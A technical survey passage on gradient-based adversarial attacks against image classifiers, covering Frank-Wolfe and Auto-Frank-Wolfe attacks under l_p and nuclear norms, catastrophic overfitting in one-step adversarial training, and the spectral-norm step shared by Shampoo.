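For the max norm and l2 balls, projection takes almost no time, so avoiding it saves little. For the l1 ball, Combettes and Pokutta (2021), in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*, found that computing v was about 100 times faster than projecting when the number of values was large. An attack speeds up by much less, because it spends most of its time computing the gradient. Combettes and Pokutta also stress that their comparison is per iteration, and a method with projection may need fewer iterations.

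In the l1 norm, Frank-Wolfe has the same weakness as the one-value step, because each v changes only one value. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 with an l1 budget of 64/255, about a fiftieth of the customary 12. Ten steps changed 2.8 values on average and lowered accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08%. Adding momentum gave nearly the same accuracy, 92.13%.

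Their PGD attack did worse, at 94.19%, but it spread this tiny budget over about 2,957 of the 3,072 values. They did not test l1-APGD or SLIDE, so the result is weak evidence of how Frank-Wolfe compares with a good l1 attack.

The clearest case for Frank-Wolfe is a norm with any other p. Combettes and Pokutta knew of no projection method specific to the l_p ball when p is not 1, 2 or infinity, and had to use a general iterative one. The equations show why. For positive entries, the nearest point δ of the ball to a point u outside it satisfies

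uᵢ = δᵢ + pμδᵢ^(p−1)

for some number μ shared by all entries. The unknown δᵢ appears both on its own and under a power, and for most p no simple formula isolates it. The steepest step satisfies

gᵢ = pμδᵢ^(p−1),

which gives δᵢ at once.

*High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (2025) leaves open whether there is a closed, bounded convex set onto which projecting is faster than exactly maximising a linear function over it. Frank-Wolfe attacks can also use balls outside the l_p family. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) uses such balls to give perturbations a chosen structure (the section on matrix norms covers one such ball).

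### Auto-Frank-Wolfe and the pixel range

Early Frank-Wolfe attacks chose v without accounting for the pixel range and clipped the image afterwards. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) introduces Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which instead finds the best v in the part of the l_p ball inside the pixel range. Any weighted average of valid images is also valid, so the attack never has to clip.

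Let roomᵢ be the distance that value i can move in the direction of its gradient's sign, and write sᵢ for |δᵢ|. The attacker wants to

maximise |g₁|s₁ + … + |gₙ|sₙ subject to s₁^p + … + sₙ^p ≤ ε^p and 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ roomᵢ.

The Lagrange method replaces the budget with a price μ on using it, which gives the function

|g₁|s₁ + … + |gₙ|sₙ − μ(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p − ε^p).

Its derivative with respect to sᵢ is |gᵢ| − pμsᵢ^(p−1). For p above 1, this is positive at sᵢ = 0 whenever gᵢ is nonzero, and it falls as sᵢ grows. Each value should therefore move until the derivative reaches zero, or until it runs out of room, whichever comes first:

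|δᵢ| = min(roomᵢ, (|gᵢ|/(pμ))^(1/(p−1))).

The sign of δᵢ is that of gᵢ, and a value with a zero gradient stays where it is.

Increasing the multiplier μ shrinks every change not capped by the pixel range, so exactly one μ uses the full l_p budget. Sorting the multipliers at which pixel values reach their limits is enough to find it. If all pixel values can move to their limits without leaving the l_p ball, μ is zero and every value with a nonzero gradient moves as far as the pixel range allows. If no value reaches its limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary l_p step, since 1/(p − 1) = q − 1.

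In the example from the l1 section, x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), g = (3, 2, −1), ε = 1, and the rooms are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. With p = 1.5 instead of 1, the steepest step without the pixel range is about (0.826, 0.367, −0.092). Clipping it gives (0.8, 0.1, −0.092), which uses 84% of the budget and gains 2.69. The exact solution also moves the first two values by their full rooms, but it uses the rest of the budget on the third, which gives (0.8, 0.1, −0.4) and a gain of 3.

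The attack sets its step size to γ = M/(2 + √k) on step k. M starts at 2 and falls by a quarter whenever Auto-PGD's two conditions detect a lack of progress. (The paper's appendix prints the rule as M/√(k + 2), which starts above 1 and would take the image out of the ball.)

In an l1.5 ball on ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues compared Auto-Frank-Wolfe with many fixed and decaying step-size schedules. Without any tuning, it came first with 75 iterations and second with 25 and 125. Respecting the pixel range improved results slightly but consistently over clipping. In l2, where Auto-PGD is also available, Auto-PGD performed very slightly better than Auto-Frank-Wolfe.

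### Choosing p between 1 and 2

Lowering p from 2 towards 1 quickly concentrates the steepest step on the values with the largest gradients. At p = 1.3, a value whose gradient is a tenth of another's moves only about 1/2,150 as far, unless the larger change reaches its limit.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of German traffic signs. For each model, dataset and p, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its value on clean images. They used l1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every larger p. (Their printed version of the Auto-Frank-Wolfe step lacks the exponent 1/(p − 1), which makes it correct only at p = 2.)

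Duhme and colleagues scored each perturbation in five ways. Two of the scores, the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, are high when a few values account for most of the change. The other three measure smoothness. Two of these compare the perturbation with blurred copies of itself, and the third measures how well a straight-line estimate from neighbouring pixels predicts each pixel. The team rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p whose lowest score was highest.

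The best p was usually between 1.3 and 1.5. It clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks, and varied more for transformers, where it was mostly between 1.4 and 1.5. For one small transformer, it rose from 1.3 after ordinary training to 1.7 after adversarial training. On average, smoothness stopped improving at about p = 1.4, and sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8.

Sparsity peaked at around p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1, as one might expect, partly because the attack at p = 1 used a different algorithm, l1-APGD. On most models, l1-APGD altered more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe did at p = 1.01, though the two norms are almost the same. At p = 1.01 the exponent in the Auto-Frank-Wolfe step is 100, so a value whose gradient is 90% of the largest moves only 0.003% as far, again ignoring the pixel range. l1-APGD starts by moving a fifth of all values. The scores at p = 1 are therefore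 a poor guide to the effect of the l1 norm itself.

The scoring method also makes an intermediate p likely to come out best. When one rescaled score falls from 1 to 0 over the range and another rises from 0 to 1, the worst score is 0 at both ends, so its maximum must lie in between, however little either score changed before rescaling. The smoothness scores also depend on the size of the perturbation as well as its shape. Halving a perturbation halves its measured roughness but leaves its Gini and Hoyer scores unchanged. The budgets fix the attack's success but not the perturbation's Euclidean size, so perturbations at larger p may look smoother partly because they are smaller.

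### Would people notice?

Duhme and colleagues did not test this. They treat sparse and smooth changes as harder to see, but none of their five scores depends on the original image. A faint smooth patch would get the same score in a clear sky, where it may stand out, and in foliage, where it may disappear. They also say they preferred comparable budgets to good-looking images, so some perturbations may be plainly visible.

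Boreiko and colleagues did ask people, but about a different kind of image. They used an adversarially trained network and large perturbation budgets to make visible changes, such as turning a cougar into a cheetah, that show what the network associates with a class. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged 94 such changes under three norms. The table gives the share of judgments in favour.

| Judgment | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
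|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the new class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The l1 changes often left single pixels in unnatural colours, and the l2 changes spread into the background. The preference for p = 1.5 fits the range that Duhme and colleagues found. But the participants judged whether a visible edit looked right, not whether they could spot a hidden one. The result also depends on the budgets of 400, 50 and 12 that Boreiko and colleagues chose for the three norms.

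## Training on one-step attacks with p between 2 and infinity

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes eleven gradient computations per batch of images, ten for the attack and one for the weights. Training on FGSM takes only two. The main obstacle to training on FGSM is catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure that Croce and Hein also saw when they trained on SLIDE. One proposed fix is to replace the sign step with the steepest step for some p between 2 and infinity.

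### Catastrophic overfitting

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a typical case, in which a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training images, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD, a stronger attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. The training loss doesn't show this failure because it is computed only on FGSM examples.

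They also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the surrounding max-norm ball. A value of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction, as they would under the straight-line approximation. At the collapse, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the attacker could no longer rely on the gradient at the image to choose the direction of the step.

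The name comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020). In it, Wong, Rice and Kolter found that one-step training could work if the attack started at a random point of the ball. From there, the attack takes a sign step of 1.25ε and clips the result. They also salvaged failing runs by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping once it dropped.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding variety, since plain FGSM produces only corners of the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety wasn't necessary.

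They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Clipping removes part of the step wherever a pixel started close to the limit it was heading for. If the starting point is uniform and the step size is α, the average squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

For α = 1.25ε, the square root of this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did almost as well as the random start, at 45.35% and 45.60% robust accuracy. The full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%. (All three runs used early stopping.)

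Random starts prevent the failure only at smaller perturbation sizes, and robust accuracy was back to 0% at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty on low gradient alignment, called GradAlign. At 8/255 it gave 47.58% robust accuracy without early stopping, compared with 50.04% for ten-step PGD and 0.02% for plain FGSM. It made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

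de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, matched GradAlign's robustness at a third of its cost. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a full sign step of ε from the noisy image, and does not clip the result to the ball. If the noise and the gradient's signs are independent, the root-mean-square change per pixel is √(4/3 + 1)ε, or 1.53ε. This is longer than FGSM's perturbation, yet the training did not collapse. A long perturbation is therefore not enough to cause the failure.

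Researchers have since proposed more remedies. *SORA* (2026) groups them into strategies that include added noise, regularisation and step sizes that adapt during training. None of these three strategies changes the norm that determines the step.

### The fixed-point equation

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, change only the norm. They noticed that one-step training collapsed with a max-norm budget of 8/255 but stayed stable with an l2 budget of 32/255, and they wanted to know what happens for p between 2 and infinity.

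Their theory starts from the best perturbation for a curved loss. Suppose that the loss is convex over the l_p ball, so that its maximum lies on the boundary. At the maximum, no allowed move can raise the loss to first order. The best perturbation must therefore already be the steepest step for the gradient at the perturbed image. Writing g(δ) for the gradient at x + δ, this gives

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ(δ)) (|gᵢ(δ)|/‖g(δ)‖_q)^(q−1).

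The right-hand side is the usual l_p step, but δ now appears on both sides. This is a fixed-point equation, so putting the solution into the right-hand side returns the same solution. An attacker can try to solve it by starting from δ = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result back in. This is a Frank-Wolfe attack with γ = 1 at every step.

For example, suppose the loss changes by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2δ₁² and the l2 budget is 0.5. The gradient at δ is (3 + 4δ₁, 4). The first substitution gives (0.3, 0.4), the second gives (0.362, 0.345), and the third gives (0.372, 0.334). The values settle at about (0.373, 0.332), where the gain is 2.73, compared with 2.68 after the first substitution.

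Mehouachi and Jabari prove that the l2 iteration converges to a single solution if

2ε‖H‖/‖g(0)‖₂ < 1,

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature of the loss in the ball. In the example, this number is 2 × 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.8. For p above 2 they also assume that every gradient entry stays away from zero on the boundary of the ball, since the sign jumps at zero and the power q − 1 is infinitely steep there.

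Their training method, l_p-FGSM, substitutes into the fixed-point equation only once, starting from a zero perturbation. The result depends only on the gradient at the original image, so it is exactly the l_p steepest step that Hölder's inequality gives. They acknowledge in a footnote that assuming convexity or linearity makes no difference to a one-step attack. Further iterations would be attempts to solve the fixed-point equation, but the equation doesn't change how l_p-FGSM perturbs an image.

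The convexity assumption is also doubtful when training collapses. Mehouachi and Jabari support it with plots of the loss around training images, which look convex after ten epochs of l_p-FGSM. A convex loss never falls below its linear approximation, so a sign step would have to raise it by at least ε‖g‖₁. But earlier work cited by de Jorge and colleagues reports that in collapsed networks, the loss along the FGSM direction rises to a sharp peak and falls again before the full step, which a convex function cannot do.

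### Concentrated gradients and the angle between steps

To explain why the norm might matter, Mehouachi and Jabari borrow a quantity from quantum physics, where it measures how many places an electron effectively occupies. Their version, the participation ratio, estimates how many entries of the gradient matter:

PR = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)².

It ranges from 1, when a single entry is nonzero, to d, the number of input values, when all entries have the same magnitude.

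The participation ratio also gives the angle between the Euclidean step and the sign step. The Euclidean step εg/‖g‖₂ has length ε. The sign step has length ε√d if no entry of g is zero. Their inner product is ε²‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, and dividing by the two lengths gives

cos θ = ‖g‖₁/(√d ‖g‖₂) = √(PR/d).

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. If all gradient entries have the same magnitude, PR is 3,072 and the cosine is 1, so the two steps point the same way. If instead 30 entries have magnitude 1 and the other 3,042 have magnitude 0.001, ‖g‖₁ is 33.04 and ‖g‖₂ is 5.48, so PR is about 36. The cosine is then √(36.4/3,072) = 0.109, and the angle between the steps is 84 degrees.

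In this concentrated gradient, the 3,042 weak entries account for only 9% of the sign step's first-order gain, but the step changes their pixels as much as the 30 important ones. A slight change in the gradient could flip the signs of many weak entries. Lowering p reduces the changes to the weak pixels, as the table shows for this gradient. The table's last two columns compare the step's Euclidean length with that of a sign step at the same ε.

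| p | Change to weak pixels, as a share of strong | Angle to the l2 step | Relative length | Relative length, even gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 84° | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 82° | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 75° | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 45° | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0° | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Mehouachi and Jabari prove that the angle between the gradient and the step never increases as p falls. They hypothesize that catastrophic overfitting occurs when max-norm steps are used with a concentrated gradient, because the wide angle leaves weaknesses that a multi-step attack can exploit. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the participation ratio dropped sharply as catastrophic overfitting began.

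A wide angle is not harmful by itself, however. If the loss is linear, the sign step is the best max-norm perturbation whatever the participation ratio. Gradient concentration can matter only if the gradient changes within the ball, so the hypothesis also requires curvature.

### Choosing p for each image

The adaptive version of l_p-FGSM picks a p for every image in the batch. It computes θ, the angle between the Euclidean and sign steps, and aims to reduce it by a small fraction β, usually between 1% and 10%. No simple formula gives the p that achieves a chosen angle, so the method uses an approximation that holds when q is close to 1:

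cos θₚ ≈ cos θ · (1 + (q − 1)ΔH),

where θₚ is the angle between the Euclidean step and the l_p step.

The entropy gap ΔH measures how unequal the gradient entries are in magnitude. Let ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁ be each entry's share of the total. Then ΔH is the plain average of −log ρᵢ over all entries, minus the average weighted by the shares ρᵢ. It is zero when all entries have the same magnitude. The method first adds a tiny constant to every |gᵢ|, because a single zero entry would otherwise make ΔH infinite.

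Setting θₚ to (1 − β)θ and solving for q gives

q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1)/ΔH,

and p follows as q/(q − 1). For the concentrated gradient above, ΔH is 6.2. With β = 0.01, the target angle is 82.9 degrees, q is 1.0215 and p is about 48. For a gradient whose entries follow a bell curve, the same β gives a p of roughly 140, which is closer to a sign step.

The approximation gets worse for larger β. With β = 0.1, the method chooses p = 5.7 for the concentrated gradient, and the resulting angle is 66 degrees instead of the target of 75. The step is then further from the sign step than intended.

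### Results with fixed and adaptive p

Mehouachi and Jabari first trained networks with the same p for every image, at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, training collapsed at p = 32 and above, and on CIFAR-100 it failed from about p = 16. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, tolerated higher values. Low values avoided this failure but gave weak protection. Across the datasets, networks trained with p = 2 or 4 kept only 20% to 40% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack in the max norm. They decided to adapt p because no single value worked well on every dataset.

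Adaptive p beat N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at all the larger budgets they tested. They trained a wide 28-layer network for 30 epochs and measured these robust accuracies:

| ε | N-FGSM, PGD | Adaptive p, PGD | N-FGSM, AutoAttack | Adaptive p, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 49.51% | 51.31% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 36.82% | 41.09% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 25.11% | 37.16% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

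The new method's lead at 16/255 shrinks from 12 points under PGD to 3.4 under AutoAttack, so PGD probably overstates its advantage. The comparison between the two attacks is inexact, because the networks' accuracies on clean images differ between the two sets of results, which suggests that the results come from separate training runs.

On ImageNet, Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs. At 6/255, adaptive p reached 19.79% robust accuracy, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for random-start FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM. They took the three comparison figures from de Jorge and colleagues instead of training those networks themselves.

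FGSM can do much better than 0.08% at this budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 6/255, using a different schedule, and got the opposite pattern. Plain FGSM kept 20.6% robust accuracy, slightly more than adaptive p's 19.79%, and random-start FGSM collapsed to 0.1%. They did not repeat the run with other random seeds. The outcome near the threshold evidently depends on training details unrelated to the norm.

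The best CIFAR-10 figure in the paper by Mehouachi and Jabari is 49.62% under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds. It comes from a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs under the rules of a public benchmark for fast adversarial training, at 8/255 with β = 0.04. The recipe includes two ingredients besides the l_p step:

- The attack starts from a noisy image, as in N-FGSM.
- A penalty keeps the network's class scores on the attacked image close to its scores on the noisy one.

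With these additions, training took 1.42 times as much computation as plain FGSM training. The l_p step alone reached 46.77% with almost no extra computation, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM, 47.77% for N-FGSM and 47.99% for GradAlign in the same benchmark.

To isolate the effect of the norm, Mehouachi and Jabari kept the noisy start and the penalty but went back to the sign step. One of the three seeds collapsed at epoch 37, and its best saved network scored 39.21%. The other two averaged 49.34%, only 0.28 points below the l_p version, although their accuracy on clean images was about 3 points lower. The l_p step's main benefit here would be preventing collapse, but one collapse in three sign-step runs and none in three l_p runs is weak evidence for that.

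Adaptive p can also fail. On CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04, the l_p step alone collapsed late in training. The reported 24.27% under AutoAttack comes from a network saved before that point. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for this dataset, so the user still has to tune β to avoid the collapse.

### Better alignment or a shorter step?

Lowering p at a fixed ε turns the step towards the gradient and also shortens it. If the gradient's entries all have the same magnitude, the sign step is d^(1/p) times as long as the l_p step, which for CIFAR-10 is a factor of 1.29 at p = 32, 1.65 at p = 16 and 55 at p = 2. A network trained on l_p steps might therefore avoid collapse simply because it faced a weaker attack.

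The fixed-p results are close to what step length alone predicts. At ε = 8/255, an l_p step changes each pixel by about 6.2/255 with p = 32 and 4.8/255 with p = 16, if all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 works up to about 6/255. Mehouachi and Jabari saw the collapse somewhere between p = 16 and p = 32, so it happened near the length at which sign steps start to fail. The networks and schedules differed, so the match is only rough.

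The length of the perturbations also explains the weak robustness at low p. With p = 2 and ε = 8/255, the training perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Training on such small perturbations could hardly make a network robust to a max-norm attack 55 times as long.

The observation that motivated the study has the same problem. The stable l2 training used a budget of 32/255, or 0.125, while a sign step at 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74. The two attacks therefore differed in length by a factor of 14, as well as in norm.

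Training on one-step l2 attacks can also collapse with longer steps. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added class-specific patterns to CIFAR-10 images and then trained on these attacks. They could induce collapse at an l2 budget of 1.5, the length of a sign step of about 7/255, but not at a budget of 1. These steps follow the gradient exactly, so in this setting at least, a zero angle to the l2 step was not enough to prevent collapse.

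The adaptive rule makes the effects of alignment and step length even harder to separate, because it lowers p most on images with concentrated gradients, where lowering p also shortens the step most. For the concentrated gradient above, β = 0.01 gives a step 20% shorter than the sign step. The random start used by Wong and colleagues shortens the step by about 11%, which was enough to stabilise training at 8/255.

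Mehouachi and Jabari derive the maximum length of the perturbation for each p and use it to argue that a lower p reduces the number of dimensions in which the perturbation acts. But they keep ε the same in every comparison and report no run that matches the lengths. One could test this by shrinking each image's sign step to the length of its adaptive l_p step. If training still collapsed, alignment would be the better explanation. If it didn't, the participation ratio might be just a way of choosing a step size. One could also stretch the l_p steps to the length of a sign step and check whether they still prevented collapse.

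The drop in the participation ratio doesn't settle the question either. A network's gradients change drastically when it collapses, so the drop could be a result of the collapse. In a supplementary analysis, Mehouachi and Jabari describe the ratio rising, then falling and partially recovering, and call these findings preliminary.

Some evidence suggests that the perturbation's length does not fully explain the collapse. N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though the part of its perturbation that follows the gradient has the full length of ε per pixel. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that adding strong enough noise to a concentrated gradient usually raises its participation ratio, which may explain this result. But N-FGSM adds noise to the image, and they note that this does not necessarily act like independent noise on the gradient.

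The effect of step size may also depend on the gradient's norm. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by gradient norm and trained a network on each group. As the step size increased, the networks trained on the groups with large gradients collapsed first. The norm does not measure how concentrated the gradient is, since doubling every entry doubles the norm but leaves the participation ratio unchanged.

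### Causes outside the step

Training can also collapse without a change in the norm or length of the step. In their main experiments, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained with ordinary FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which CIFAR-10 training is normally stable, but added a faint pattern to each image that identified its class. Training collapsed when the pattern's strength was close to ε. When the pattern was much weaker, the network did not use it, and when it was much stronger, the network could classify robustly from the pattern alone.

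They explain collapse as a shortcut. A pattern of this strength makes clean images easy to classify, but a network that uses only the pattern cannot withstand an attack, so a robust network has to combine it with harder features of the photograph. With patterns of strength 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, the network combined the two until about the eighth epoch, then collapsed and relied on the patterns alone. A network trained with PGD on the same images kept using both. Adding the patterns changed only the data, so the geometry of the step cannot fully explain the collapse, though the patterns may have caused it by making the loss more curved.

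Other accounts describe what the network learns or loses. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. Here the trigger is the perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. These findings may describe different aspects of the same event, and neither rules out an effect of step length.

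*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed timeline of the collapse. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. In finer measurements, this cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did.

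Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. On this account, the collapse is a drift of the weights in a direction that barely changes the one-step training loss, so the optimiser does little to correct it.

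Pan addresses collapse without changing the norm. The method trains on a sign step from a random start, adds two penalties that keep the network's scores on clean and attacked images similar, and resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Four CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with no lasting collapse, 0.8 points above the best l_p-FGSM recipe on the same benchmark. Without the resets, half of the runs collapsed. The resets were not enough for plain FGSM training, because its averaged weights eventually drifted too.

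## Matrix norms: low-rank image changes and the Muon optimiser

The l_p norms don't depend on where the pixels are. If an attacker shuffles the entries of a perturbation, its l1, l2 and max norms stay the same, even if the shuffle turns a soft shadow into static. Matrix norms do depend on how the entries line up in rows and columns. Each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image is a 32-by-32 matrix, and the weights of a network layer also form a matrix, so steepest descent under a matrix norm can be used both to attack images and to train networks.

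### Singular values and two dual norms

Every matrix G is a sum of simple patterns:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The columns uᵢ have unit length and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the rows vᵢᵀ. The weights σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values of G. Each pattern uᵢvᵢᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row. In matrix form the sum is G = USVᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of S.

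The spectral norm of G is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which G can stretch a vector. The nuclear norm, also called the trace norm, is the sum of the singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the Euclidean length of the entries of G. These are the max, l1 and l2 norms of the singular values, so the spectral and nuclear norms are dual to each other and the Frobenius norm is its own dual.

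To see why, we can write the inner product of G with a perturbation D (the sum of the products of their matching entries) as σ₁(u₁ᵀDv₁) + σ₂(u₂ᵀDv₂) + …. If the spectral norm of D is at most ε, no bracketed term can exceed ε, so the gain is at most ε times the nuclear norm of G. The step εUVᵀ reaches this bound, keeping all the gradient's patterns but giving them equal weight.

A nuclear-norm constraint limits the sum of the perturbation's singular values to ε. Adding a rank-one pattern abᵀ, with a and b of length 1, increases the loss to first order by aᵀGb, which is at most σ₁. The top singular pair attains this maximum, so the attacker's best perturbation is εu₁v₁ᵀ.

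Let G = diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let ε = 1.

| Norm | Steepest step | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|
| spectral | diag(1, 1) | 4 |
| Frobenius | diag(0.949, 0.316) | 3.16 |
| nuclear | diag(1, 0) | 3 |

On a diagonal matrix, these are the sign, Euclidean and single-entry steps. The spectral and sign steps differ on the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It has the same singular values, so the three gains are the same, but the spectral step is still diag(1, 1), even though all four gradient entries are positive. A sign step would put 1 in every entry and gain 6, but its spectral norm is 2, so halving it to fit the budget leaves a gain of only 3.

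### Nuclear-norm attacks on images

*Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2020) uses the Frank-Wolfe method to attack images under a nuclear-norm budget. Each iteration adds a multiple of u₁v₁ᵀ, computed from the latest gradient, so after five iterations from the original image the perturbation has rank at most five. The attack needs only the top singular pair, which takes much less computation than the full decomposition required to project onto the nuclear-norm ball.

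A rank-one pattern is one brightness profile running down the image multiplied by another running across it. On a 32-by-32 channel, 63 numbers determine the pattern, compared with 1,024 for an arbitrary perturbation. Kazemi and colleagues judged by eye that their perturbations varied smoothly, while PGD's jumped from pixel to pixel, and that larger budgets blurred the image. The smoothness must come partly from the gradients, since a checkerboard is also a rank-one pattern.

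They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained against max-norm attacks. FGSM and PGD had a max-norm budget of 8/255, and PGD and the nuclear attack ran for 20 iterations. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Nuclear, ε = 1 | Nuclear, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25% | 55.91% | 49.95% | 44.28% | 3.06% |
| Wide ResNet | 85.1% | 59.06% | 52.49% | 43.16% | 2.82% |
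| ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 61.44% | 53.01% | 40.97% | 2.64% |

The attack looks very strong in the last column, but its perturbations there had an average Euclidean length of 3.37 on the ResNet-18, twice PGD's 1.68. A nuclear budget of 1 gives a fairer comparison, because the average length was then 1.38, and the attack still beat PGD by almost six points. However, 1.38 is nearly three times the usual l2 budget, and an ordinary l2 attack of that length might have done as well.

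Kazemi and colleagues wanted to test defences that assume adversarial noise has no low-rank structure. One of these, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and fills them in again on the assumption that the true image is nearly low-rank. PGD was stronger than the nuclear attack on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks with ME-Net, even when the nuclear budget was 3, so the nuclear attack did not expose a special weakness in this defence.

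The same researchers attacked ImageNet models in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 38.3% accuracy under a nuclear-norm attack with a budget of 1 and 42.07% under PGD at 2/255, though PGD's perturbations were twice as long. PGD reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 0.2% accuracy, compared with 19.67% for the nuclear-norm attack, but its perturbations were more than three times as long.

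They also attacked networks with a certificate, a guarantee that no perturbation up to a given Euclidean length changes the label. One network had a certified accuracy of 52.26% at length 0.25, but its accuracy under attack was only 48.66% with a nuclear-norm budget of 0.25. A matrix's Euclidean length is its Frobenius norm, which never exceeds its nuclear norm, so the certificate covers low-rank perturbations within this budget and accuracy should not have fallen below 52.26%. The budget probably applied to each colour channel separately, which would let the whole perturbation be longer than 0.25. The CIFAR-10 figures also suggest this, because a single matrix of nuclear norm 1 cannot have length 1.38.

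To confine the blur to part of an image, the attacker divides the image into rectangles and limits the sum of their nuclear norms. The steepest step then puts a rank-one pattern in a single rectangle, the one whose gradient has the largest spectral norm. Both papers print this rule with the nuclear norm instead, which contradicts the dual norm in the 2020 appendix. Suppose the gradient has singular values 3 and 1 in one rectangle and 2.5 and 2.5 in another. An attacker following the printed rule would pick the second and gain 2.5 per unit of budget, while the first would give 3. Attackers can also make changes count more towards the limit in some rectangles, for instance in smooth areas, where people notice them more easily.

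These accuracies are out of date, but researchers still use low-rank perturbations. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (2024) fixes the rank in advance by writing the perturbation as a product of two thin matrices and taking normalized gradient steps on both. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) uses the nuclear Frank-Wolfe attack as a baseline. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that perturbations from ordinary attacks already lie mostly in a few dominant directions, and uses this to make black-box attacks more efficient.

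### The same rule for weights

In training, G is the gradient with respect to a weight matrix W, and the engineer subtracts the steepest step instead of adding it. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, showed that two popular optimisers take such steps once their running averages are switched off. Adam's step is then sign(G), the max-norm step. Shampoo computes

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4).

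Each outer factor divides every singular value by its own square root. Together they cancel the singular values and leave UVᵀ, the spectral step.

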